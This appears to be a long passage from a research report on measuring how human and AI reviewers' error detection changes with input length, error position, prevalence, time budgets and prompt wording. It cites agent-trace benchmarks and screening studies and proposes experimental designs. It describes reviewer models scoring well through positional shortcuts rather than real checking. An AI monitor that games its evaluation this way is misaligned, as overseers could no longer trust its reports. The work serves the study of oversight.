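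In *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the position of an error affected scores differently in two tasks. They used GPT-4o to insert errors into step-by-step solutions to questions with images. In the first task, a model saw the whole solution and rated every step. In the second, it saw only the steps so far and chose between a right and a wrong next step. As the error moved from step 2 to step 10, scores in the first task stayed fairly level and sometimes rose, while scores in the second generally fell.

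The constraint helps explain the difference. In the second task, nothing follows the error, so A = 0 and B = L. The error's position is then the same as the input's length, and either could explain the fall. In the first task, a later error has more text before it and, in a solution of a given length, less after it. But an error at step 10 requires a solution with at least ten steps, so later errors also come from longer solutions, which may belong to harder questions. Errors were most common at step 4, so there are fewer cases for estimating performance at late steps.

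Finding the first error is harder than judging each step. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on records of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that one early mistake leads to others, which makes the original harder to pick out. An early error leaves more steps in which this can happen, so early errors may look harder to find when only the first error is scored than when every step is scored.

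The kind of error can also affect where models locate it. In students' mathematics solutions, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models located misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, and missing or extra variables slightly too early, but showed no such pattern for calculation mistakes. An experimenter who planted misunderstandings near the start and calculation mistakes near the end could easily mistake this difference for an effect of position, so each kind of error should appear at every position.

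### Why natural errors cluster

Even if every step is equally likely to go wrong, the first error in a long record tends to come early. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Among 20-step records with at least one error, the first error falls in the first half 74% of the time. Among 100-step records, the figure is more than 99%. The typical relative position of the first error therefore changes with length, even though the agent's error rate per step stays the same.

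Error labels in real collections also cluster by position. Naagarajan and Streif measured the position of the labelled step on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It averaged 0.37 and 0.46 in the two parts of Who&When, and between 0.39 and 0.43 in the four sets of ProcessBench. In their own customer-service records, the average was as high as 1.00 where most labels marked the point at which the agent gave up, but 0.42 in the failures that a replay could confirm. How annotators define the error can therefore determine whether it appears early or late.

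### How well a guess by position can do

A reviewer who has learned where errors usually occur can look skilled without checking anything. In the example with a 10% error rate, a reviewer who always names step 1 is right 15% of the time in ten-step records and 10% in 100-step records. This reviewer would appear to handle long records well, and would score ten times as high as a random guess on the 100-step records.

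In the automatically generated part of Who&When, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time, while always naming the first, middle or last step was right at most 14.2% of the time. The best result in the original Who&When paper for those records was 25.4%. Naagarajan and Streif also tried naming the most common error position among other records of the same length, which was right 20.0% of the time. A length curve needs this kind of baseline because the typical error position can change with length, but with few records at each length, there is little data for estimating that position.

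*Auditing Failure Attribution* tested position rules on Who&When Pro, a newer collection with planted errors. For each agent system, the rule always named the last step or the one before it, whichever worked better on other tasks. It was right in 51.4% of 6,257 text records, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 79% across systems. On records of agents that answer questions about videos, always naming the last step scored 63.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 59.8%. The lower score doesn't mean GPT-4.1 was only guessing, because in one of the two video systems it found 27 errors that the rule missed, though it missed 39 that the rule found. The difference between the two scores doesn't show these disagreements, so it helps to report both counts.

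Training can teach a model to rely on such a rule. In one set of Who&When Pro records, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 cases. After training on these records, two small models found at least 99.7% of the errors in records they had not seen, 41 points more than GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, compared with at most 9 points for the untrained models.

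A reviewer's tendency to pick certain positions can also produce a false length effect. In one set of Naagarajan and Streif's airline records, GPT-4o matched the label in all seven records with at most five steps but in only six of the 32 longer ones. In 18 of those 32, it named one of the first two steps, apparently looking for an early cause, while the label usually marked the late point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this labeling convention to another model, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on the same set rose from 5% to 31%. Anyone plotting accuracy against length under the original instructions would have mistaken a disagreement about which step counts as the error for a failure to cope with length.

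### A grid of positions

To separate the effects of text before and after the error, the experimenter should choose the two distances directly instead of choosing a length and a percentage. The cells in this example show the total length in tokens:

| | 500 after | 4,000 after | 16,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 before | 1,000 | 4,500 | 16,500 |
| 4,000 before | 4,500 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,000 before | 16,500 | 20,000 | 32,000 |

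Reading across a row shows the effect of more text after the error, and reading down a column shows the effect of more text before it. The two 16,500-token cells have the same length but put the error near opposite ends, so a difference between them can't come from length. The diagonal from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens keeps the error at the midpoint. If detection is lower at 32,000 tokens than in both 16,500-token cells, the grid can't show whether the cause is the extra length or the error's distance from both ends.

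Every cell should contain the same errors, each inside the same short excerpt with its evidence. The experimenter can then move the filler around the excerpt without changing the error's immediate surroundings. The steps of an agent record have to stay in order, so the experimenter can instead vary B by changing where the record starts, and A by changing where it ends, as long as the evidence stays in.

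Each combination of input length and error position also needs matching inputs with the error corrected, because a reviewer may be less willing to flag errors in the middle of an input. That would lower the detection rate there even if the reviewer could tell errors from correct text just as well as elsewhere.

The results should include one plot of detection against distance from the start, with a separate line for each distance from the end, and a second plot with the two distances swapped. For localisation, the baselines in each length band should include rules that always name the same step, such as the second. To predict performance on real work, the experimenter can weight each combination of distances by how often natural errors occur there. Estimating those frequencies requires a careful search of whole records, since annotators may also overlook errors in the middle.

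## Setting error frequency, instructions and review effort

Two experimenters could hide the same false figure on the same page of the same 50-page bus report and still get very different detection rates if one gives reviewers 20 minutes and the other gives them an afternoon, or if one asks for a general review and the other tells reviewers that the report contains an error. Some of these conditions also change unintentionally with report length, which confounds the measured effect of length on detection.

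### Time and token budgets

A limit of 20 minutes per input gives a reviewer four minutes for each page of a 5-page report and 24 seconds for each page of a 50-page one. To see how much this alone can do, suppose that a reviewer who spends m minutes on a page notices an error there with probability

1 − e^(−0.4m)

whatever the length of the report. The table shows the resulting detection rates under three budgets. The times in the last row are examples of what a reviewer might choose.

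| Budget | 5 pages | 50 pages | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total time | 20 minutes: 80% | 20 minutes: 15% | Length and haste together |
| Same time per page | 20 minutes: 80% | 200 minutes: 80% | Length, plus any tiredness from a longer session |
| No limit | 25 minutes: 86% | 100 minutes: 55% | Length and the reviewer's patience |

Length has no effect of its own in this example, yet two of the three budgets produce a steep fall. To isolate length, an experimenter should therefore allow the same time per page. To forecast real oversight, the experimenter should use the budget that overseers will have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who check AI-generated research may face pressure to review a lot of it quickly, so a tight limit can be realistic.

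Time pressure seems to reduce the ability to detect errors as well as the time spent reading. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure had lower accuracy and sensitivity. When an image contained no threat, they searched faster but covered less of it before deciding.

Without a time limit, reviewers decide when to stop. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model of visual search in which people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up. If reviewers spend fewer minutes per page on long reports before giving up, the curve also measures their decision to stop.

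The experimenter should report detection per unit of effort as well as per input, because the two measures can favour different reading speeds. If each 50-page report contains one error, a reader who takes 20 minutes per report finds 0.44 errors an hour, while one who takes 200 minutes finds 0.24, because the first seconds on a page are the most productive. A manager with hundreds of reports and few reviewers might prefer the quick reading, but someone who must rely on one particular report would not.

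For AI reviewers, the budget is usually a number of tokens. A cap of 10,000 reasoning tokens allows 2,000 per page for five pages and 200 per page for fifty. Removing the cap doesn't guarantee equal effort, because many models adjust how long they reason. The experimenter should record the tokens, tool calls and cost of every review, and whether the model stopped by itself or hit a limit. In Paina and colleagues' software audits, for example, the divided audits cost far more than the single-session ones, so comparing them requires the score per dollar as well as the score per project.

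### When errors are rare

Most experiments put an error in half or all of the inputs, but a real reviewer may encounter an error in only one input out of hundreds. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for targets in arrays of objects somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the arrays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

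Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with a similar design. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, in arrays of 3 to 18 pictures of objects. Ten of them could not change their first answer. Those ten missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the arrays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. As tools became rarer, their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. These rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2%, so the searchers had become more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at telling tools from other objects.

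The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, with no statistically significant effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses were slips, in which people had got used to pressing the "no target" key and did so before they could stop themselves. Participants took less than three seconds on average to respond. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a report and then writes comments has plenty of time to correct a slip, so slips probably matter much less in document review.

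Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found that searchers were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The increase in reluctance was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. It also tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Despite these limits, experimenters should hold feedback until the end unless real reviewers also get it after each report, because reviewers learn from it how rare the errors are.

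People may also search differently when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of earlier research, reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Both findings suggest that a reviewer who expects to find nothing may skip parts of a long report.

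The best evidence from real work on how rarity affects detection comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital. The setting and the prevalence both changed, so the comparison can't prove that rarity caused the difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

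In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. An email experiment gives some evidence that rarity does increase misses in text. People who handled 300 simulated messages were more vulnerable to attacks when 1% of the messages were attacks than when 5% or 20% were.

How often each kind of error occurs may also affect how well reviewers catch it. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players found 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of that gap may come from their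 appearance. But an experiment that includes equal numbers of every kind of error may overstate how well reviewers catch the kinds that are rare in practice.

A length experiment can also make errors rarer per page without changing the share of inputs that contain one. If every report has one planted error, the short reports have one in five pages and the long ones have one in fifty. By page 40, a reader of a long report may have seen 39 sound pages and stopped expecting errors. To test for this, the experimenter can add a version of the 50-page report with ten errors, one for every five pages, and compare how often readers detect the one error that all three versions share.

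*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing, names its equal mix of phishing and legitimate emails as a limitation, and explains that realistic rates would require participants to assess far more messages. Long reports would add even more work, because testing 50 errors at 1% prevalence takes 5,000 reports. One compromise is to measure the main curve at 50% prevalence and repeat only the shortest and longest inputs at, say, 10%. If the lower prevalence reduces detection more at one length than at the other, the main curve has the wrong slope for real work.

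There seems to be no published test of whether AI reviewers, like human reviewers, miss more errors when errors are rare. A model that reviews each input in a new session can't learn from earlier inputs that errors are rare, so it lacks one cause of the human effect. It could still learn this from the prompt, and a model that reviews many inputs in one session could learn it from the inputs themselves. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that an earlier audit made models more lenient, which shows that previous work in a session can shift a model's threshold for reporting errors, but their experiment did not vary how common errors were.

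### What a flag is worth at different frequencies

Prevalence changes the value of a flag even if the reviewer behaves in exactly the same way. If π is the prevalence, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate for whole inputs, the share of flagged inputs that really contain an error is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of inputs that contain errors and 5% of inputs that don't. If half of 1,000 inputs contain errors, the reviewer correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 25, so 94% of the flags are correct. If only 1% contain errors, the reviewer correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 14% of the flags are correct. The same arithmetic applies to human and AI reviewers.

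Greater caution would increase the share of flags that are correct, but the reviewer would miss more errors. If the reviewer raised the threshold until detection was 63% and false alarms were 1.6%, with the same ability to tell errors from correct text, a little under 30% of the flags would be correct at 1% prevalence. The share of errors missed would rise from 20% to 37%. A length curve from an experiment at 50% prevalence can therefore look reassuring at every length while most of the flags in real use are wrong.

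Results from material with many errors need the same caution. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of its 316 reports (83.2%), or more than four mistakes per paper. In papers with far fewer mistakes, the same number of false reports per paper would make up a larger share of all reports. The study measured detection in a separate test, where the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so the two percentages describe performance on different errors.

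### Instructions that give the error away

A reviewer who knows that a report contains an error doesn't have to decide whether to object, and can keep reading until something looks wrong, then name the most suspicious passage. A reviewer who doesn't know this can stop early and approve the report. Knowing the kind of error also helps, because a reviewer looking for a wrong total can skip every paragraph without numbers.

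Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured how telling two AI models what to check affected their detection of 145 errors planted in 55 machine-learning papers. The errors included numbers that contradicted a table, reversed conclusions and false descriptions of figures. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the claims about figures against the images.

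In log-odds, the gain is about 0.7. If only the long inputs in an experiment came with such an instruction, it could hide most of the drop of 1 in the earlier examples. The instruction also described several of the planted errors, so the gain may reflect the hint about what to look for as well as greater care. Alharbi gave it only with altered papers, so it is unclear whether the models would also have reported more problems in sound ones. Both models are also well behind current ones.

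Telling a reviewer that a text contains errors may have little effect if the reviewer is already looking for them. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 four-sentence passages with three to seven language errors each. Replacing the question "Does this text have errors?" with a statement that it had errors changed the number reported by a statistically significant amount for only two models, which listed about 0.6 more on average. Both versions asked directly about errors, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing a general review request into a request to find errors. It also didn't measure false alarms on error-free text, because every passage contained errors.

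Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage contained exactly two fewer errors than it did, or exactly two more. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, close to the difference of four between the prompts. The two Gemini models' counts changed by about 0.2 or less. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and five false ones.

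Even stating the correct number of errors mostly made the results look better. In a version of the test with corrected texts, it raised the score for matching the number of errors by 0.22 on average, but the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. The two scores use different scales, but a count that matches the answer key is poor evidence that the model found the right errors.

Specifying the number of errors in the prompt can also distort a length curve. If every prompt specifies one error, a reviewer who follows it reports one error at every length. False alarms then can't accumulate with length as they would in real work, and a reviewer who notices nothing has to guess. If the prompt specifies one error for short inputs and ten for long ones, the instruction itself makes the answers longer for long inputs.

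The main experiment should use the instruction that real reviewers will get, with the same wording at every length. A second group of reviewers can be told what kind of error to look for, to show why detection falls. Suppose that ordinary reviewers catch 60% of the errors in short reports and 25% in long ones, while reviewers given the hint catch 70% and 65%. The second group can recognise most of the errors even in long reports, so the ordinary reviewers probably failed to look for them or chose not to report them. Both groups should also review a corrected copy of each report, in case the hint makes reviewers suspicious of everything.

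### Tiredness and time on task

A human reviewer reaches the last pages of a long report later in a working session than those of a short one. Research on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, gives some reason to worry that the reviewer may miss more errors in those pages. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* recounts that decades of experiments, beginning with radar monitoring, found that detection declines with time on task. In demanding tasks, the decline can begin within five to ten minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes under high workload and then fell at an increasing rate.

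But the same paper on breast cancer found that mammogram readers mostly improved as a session went on. It suggests that their task differs from radar monitoring because the images are more varied, signs of disease stay visible, and readers can look for as long as they need. Doctors may also be more motivated than volunteers in an experiment. Document review resembles mammography in most of these ways, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that reviewers get worse. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the European Union limits airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes.

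An experimenter can separate tiredness from length by planting the same error in three places:

- in a 5-page report that reviewers read at the start of a session
- in the same report, read after an hour of other review work
- on page 16 of a 50-page report, which reviewers who spend four minutes a page reach after an hour

Different reviewers should take each version. The difference between the early and late readings of the short report estimates the effect of time on task. Comparing the late reading with the long report then shows the effect of length at about the same level of tiredness. In the rest of the experiment, reviewers should see short and long reports in random order, with breaks at the same intervals. Reading all the short reports in the morning and all the long ones in the afternoon would make tiredness look like an effect of length.

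These findings don't transfer directly to AI models. A model that starts a new session for each input carries nothing over from earlier inputs. If it reviews twenty reports in one session, any decline on the later ones could come from the preceding text, the model's earlier verdicts or a budget that is running out. Separate sessions rule out these explanations, but if the model will review a queue in one session in actual use, the experiment also needs to test that setup.

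### What airport screening can teach

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' real work for years. With *threat image projection*, a system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system adds a threat to about 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records every projected threat that the screener misses.

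Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. If screeners missed more than a tenth of the threats, about 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Decisions with consequences for an individual call for a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 projected threats per screener, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data. At the airport's target of projecting threats into 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to examine roughly 5,900 bags to see that many.

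Scores on the projected threats also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. A score can predict which screeners do better on real threats even if the detection rate for real threats is higher or lower than the rate for projected ones.

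Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to detect. They estimated that removing this effect would raise the overall miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

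Planting threats also changes the task it is meant to measure, because it makes targets more common. Airports want the extra targets to reduce misses, but this is hard to achieve in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattered known targets with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target people had practised on. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

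An organisation could use the same method to measure detection in its document reviews. It would plant errors in about 3% of the reports in the normal queue, tell reviewers beforehand that it does this, and reveal each planted error after the review. The reviewer would then check the original passage before anyone relied on the report. The share of altered reports should be the same at every length, or reviewers may learn which lengths to distrust. Some reports also need harmless edits to measure false alarms, because projecting threats into passengers' bags measures only hits and misses.

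The main difficulty is getting enough reports. Someone who reviews 500 a year would see only 15 planted errors, far too few to measure how that person's detection rate changes with report length. A team of 20 would see 300, or 100 in each of three length bands. At a detection rate of 50%, the standard error in each band would be about five points. Planting errors is easier with AI reviewers, because the experimenter can run them on a copy of the real queue, with and without the errors, while the original reports go through the usual review.

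## Analysing the curve and testing it on real errors

An experimenter can collect thousands of judgements by having AI reviewers work through a copy of the real queue. The experimenter still has to choose which versions of each error to compare, decide how to analyse the results, and check whether they hold for errors that nobody planted. The design below is illustrative, and its results are invented.

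### A worked design

The experimenter plants 200 errors, one at a time, in 50 host documents. Each error sits in an excerpt of about 1,000 tokens that contains all the evidence needed to recognise it. The same excerpt also appears inside inputs of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. At each of these lengths, the filler goes entirely after the excerpt, half on each side, or entirely before it. The filler is either real work from the same source or ordinary prose on another subject. Every input has a corrected twin with a harmless edit at the same place. The number of judgements is

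200 × (1 + 3 × 3 × 2) × 2 = 7,600

The reviewer sees each input in a new session, with the same instruction and the same reasoning budget per page. Half the inputs contain an error, so the results need the prevalence adjustment before they apply to a queue where errors are rare.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| A faulty input and its corrected twin | The response to the error, apart from the reviewer's readiness to flag that passage |
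| The excerpt and a 4,000-token version | The effect of adding any surrounding text, including the need to search |
| 4,000 and 64,000 tokens, all filler after the excerpt | More text after the error |
| 4,000 and 64,000 tokens, all filler before the excerpt | More text before the error |
| Three positions, same length and filler | The position of the error |
| Two fillers, same length and position | What real work adds beyond its bulk, such as similar passages or helpful context |

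The reviewer would read about 202 million tokens, three-quarters of them in the longest inputs. Dropping the middle position at 64,000 tokens would cut the total by a quarter. This is a better way to reduce the total than using fewer errors, because the precision of the results depends mainly on the number of different errors.

The full design is impractical for human reviewers. Each error has 38 versions, counting the corrected ones, and a person should see only one of them. That would take 38 people, each reading 200 inputs that average about 40 pages. At four minutes a page, each person would need more than 500 hours. A study with human reviewers would have to be limited to the excerpt and one longer version.

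### Pairing the results by error

The simplest analysis compares the reviewer's result for each error in the excerpt with its result for the same error in a long version. Suppose the reviewer catches 70 of 100 errors in the excerpts and 60 in one of the long versions. It might catch 52 errors in both versions, 18 only in the excerpt and 8 only in the long version, and miss 22 in both. The ten-point fall is the difference between the 18 errors lost and the 8 gained. McNemar's test, which Mahmud used to compare real and planted bugs, uses only those 26 errors because the result for the other 74 didn't change.

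Pairing reduces the number of errors the experimenter has to plant. If a is the share of errors lost and b the share gained, the number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96√(a + b) + 0.84√(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With a = 18% and b = 8%, the formula gives about 200 pairs. If the short and long inputs contained different errors, the experimenter would need about 356 errors in each group, or 712 in all. Son and colleagues could compare only 36 errors in SPOT. With 36 pairs and the same share of changed outcomes, a single run per version would have 80% power only if the fall were about 23 points or more.

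The saving from pairing depends on how consistent the reviewer is. If catching an error in the excerpt were unrelated to catching it in the long version, the reviewer would lose 28% of the errors and gain 18% between the excerpt and the long version, and the experimenter would need about 359 pairs. Running the excerpts twice shows how many outcomes change by chance alone. If 8% of errors are lost and 8% gained between two identical runs, chance is enough to explain the 8% gained in the long version.

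### A regression for the whole design

Paired comparisons use two versions at a time. A logistic regression uses all the longer versions together and estimates how the effects combine. For the faulty inputs, the model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ℓ + β₂b + β₃f + β₄s + β₅ℓb + β₆ℓf + β₇ℓs + u + v

Here p is the probability of detection, and ℓ is the number of doublings beyond 4,000 tokens, so it equals 0, 2 or 4. The position b is −½ when all the filler follows the excerpt, 0 when half is on each side and ½ when all of it comes first. The filler type f is 1 for real work and 0 for unrelated prose. Finally, s is the log-odds of detecting the error in earlier calibration runs on the excerpt, minus the average for all the errors. It stands in for salience, although it also reflects how hard the error is to check.

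| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of catching a typical error at 4,000 tokens, with unrelated filler on both sides |
| β₁ℓ | Change with each doubling of length under those conditions |
| β₂b | Difference at 4,000 tokens between putting all the filler first and putting it all last |
| β₃f | Difference that real work makes at 4,000 tokens |
| β₄s | How far errors that were easy in the excerpt stay easy in longer inputs |
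| β₅ℓb | Whether the effect of length depends on where the filler goes |
| β₆ℓf | Whether detection falls faster when real work supplies the extra length |
| β₇ℓs | Whether length affects easy errors more or less than hard ones |
| u | How much easier or harder this error is than s predicts |
| v | How much easier or harder errors are in this host document |

Suppose β₀ = 0.85, β₁ = −0.2, β₃ = 0 and β₆ = −0.15. The reviewer then catches 70% of typical errors at 4,000 tokens with either filler. At 64,000 tokens, which is four doublings, the rate is 51% with unrelated filler and 37% with real work. A report that gave only β₁ would omit the larger fall with real work.

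The terms u and v are *random effects*, which means the model estimates how widely errors and documents vary without giving each one its own fixed coefficient. Leaving them out would treat the 3,600 longer faulty inputs as independent observations, although they contain only 200 errors. If the outcomes for the same error have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of an overall detection rate near 50% is about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 points if the outcomes were independent. The model should also let the effect of length vary from error to error, because otherwise the standard error of β₁ will be too small.

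If the raw results show that the reviewer does worst in the middle, the experimenter should give the beginning, middle and end separate terms, because a single coefficient for position can't describe that pattern. The coefficients describe a typical error, and the average curve across all errors is usually flatter, as in the earlier example with three levels of salience. So to forecast an average detection rate, the experimenter should calculate a probability for each error and then take the mean.

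The same regression can include the corrected twins if the outcome is whether the reviewer flags the target passage. The model then also needs a term for whether the error is present and that term's interactions with the others. The plain length term shows whether the reviewer flags correct passages more or less often as inputs grow. The interaction between length and the presence of an error shows whether the reviewer gets worse at telling correct passages from incorrect ones.

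### The curve beyond the tested lengths

Suppose detection is 76% at 4,000 tokens, 73% at 16,000 and 60% at 64,000. A line on which the log-odds of detection fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of length passes within three points of all three results, and so does a line on which they fall by a fixed amount with each additional 1,000 tokens. With 200 judgements at each length, the standard errors are about three points, so the data hardly distinguish between the two.

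At 256,000 tokens, however, the first line predicts a detection rate of 53% and the second predicts 12%. The reviewer may also reach a limit that did not apply at shorter lengths, such as a model's maximum input length. Finding the detection rate for 256,000-token records therefore requires testing records of that length.

### Predicting the detection of natural errors

Even within the tested lengths, a curve from planted errors is only a forecast for real work. The experimenter should write the forecast down before testing the reviewer on natural errors. For each natural error, the experimenter records the input's length, the amount of text before and after the error, and how often reviewers catch it in a short excerpt. The fitted model uses these measurements and its terms for real work to calculate the probability that the reviewer catches the error. The forecast for each length band is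 the average of these probabilities.

The forecast can be right about some things and wrong about others:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from planted errors | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Natural errors, reviewer A | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| Natural errors, reviewer B | 58% | 40% | 20% |

For reviewer A, the forecast has the right slope but is too high. The natural errors are harder by about 0.6 in log-odds at every length, so subtracting 0.6 from the forecast log-odds would correct it. For reviewer B, the forecast is nearly right for short inputs, but detection falls by 38 points instead of the predicted 20 as inputs get longer. If both reviewers had the same forecast, it also failed to predict that A would do worse than B on short inputs and better on long ones.

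These failures matter for different decisions. An overseer needs the level to estimate how many errors will get through, the slope to decide how long a piece of work to give one reviewer, and the ranking to choose between reviewers. A single correlation between planted and natural scores isn't enough to check all three.

Existing tests, such as Mahmud's comparison of real and planted bugs, mostly compare overall detection rates. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle conflicting business documents, compared 282 synthetic conflicts with 27 natural ones. Five models' recognition rates for the two kinds differed by about four points, and the paper treats the kinds as equivalent because the confidence interval for the difference lies within ±20 points. That margin is wide enough to include the difference between recognising 60% of one kind and 45% of the other. With 27 natural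 conflicts, a single model's accuracy on them can have a standard error of nearly ten points.

Estimating a slope takes far more data. Each natural error usually appears at only one length, so the experimenter can't compare how often the same error is detected at different lengths. Even if the forecast had no uncertainty, detecting a fall ten points steeper than predicted would take about 350 natural errors in each of the shortest and longest length bands.

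Running a reviewer on unaltered work gives a detection rate only if someone knows which errors the work contains. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults planted in records of medical agents, and a rule-based checker caught 71%. The researchers then ran their methods on 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. The step checker flagged nine, but its detection rate on these runs can't be calculated because nobody knows how many errors it missed.

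The nine cases do support the planted test in another way, because they show that the grader also misses one of the planted kinds of error in real runs. In all nine, the agent rightly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. In the planted test, the grader had accepted all 38 records from which the researchers had removed a laboratory check.

This kind of test is needed even when each planted error looks realistic, because the set as a whole can still be unrepresentative. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that annotators mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work. They also rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real students' errors, 4.27 against 3.78. But two types, faulty conditions and boundary mistakes, made up 68% of the AI's errors, while the students' mistakes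 were more varied.

### Traverse as a test on long agent runs

Traverse, a collection of 1,423 agent runs, is a useful target for such a forecast. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in each of the 885 failed runs. A first mistake is the earliest thought or action that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led the task off course. Six AI judges then tried to identify that step.

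| | Software repair | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 306 | 541 | 38 |
| Average steps in a failed run | 27.8 | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Best judge, exact step | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Worst judge, exact step | 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22.7% (Qwen 3.5) | 36.8% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Accuracy is much lower in the two domains with longer runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that length, not domain, causes the difficulty, because localisation errors are also largest on the longest runs within each domain. But the paper gives no accuracy figures by length, and it has an unfilled placeholder where it should cite the chart that supports this claim.

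Even with that chart, the conclusion wouldn't follow. One of the paper's measures, the average distance between the judge's guess and the right step, grows with the run's length even if the judge guesses at random. A random guess is off by about a third of the run's length on average, which is roughly 10 steps in a 30-step run and 50 in a 150-step run.

Guessing also gives higher exact accuracy in short runs. Half of the first mistakes in the science runs fall within the first three steps, so always naming the most common of those steps would be right at least 18% of the time. Guessing explains only part of the gap. The labels may also contribute, because annotators could see suggestions from AI judges while marking the science runs. They had instructions to verify every step independently, but the suggestions may still have drawn their labels towards the answers that AI judges tend to give.

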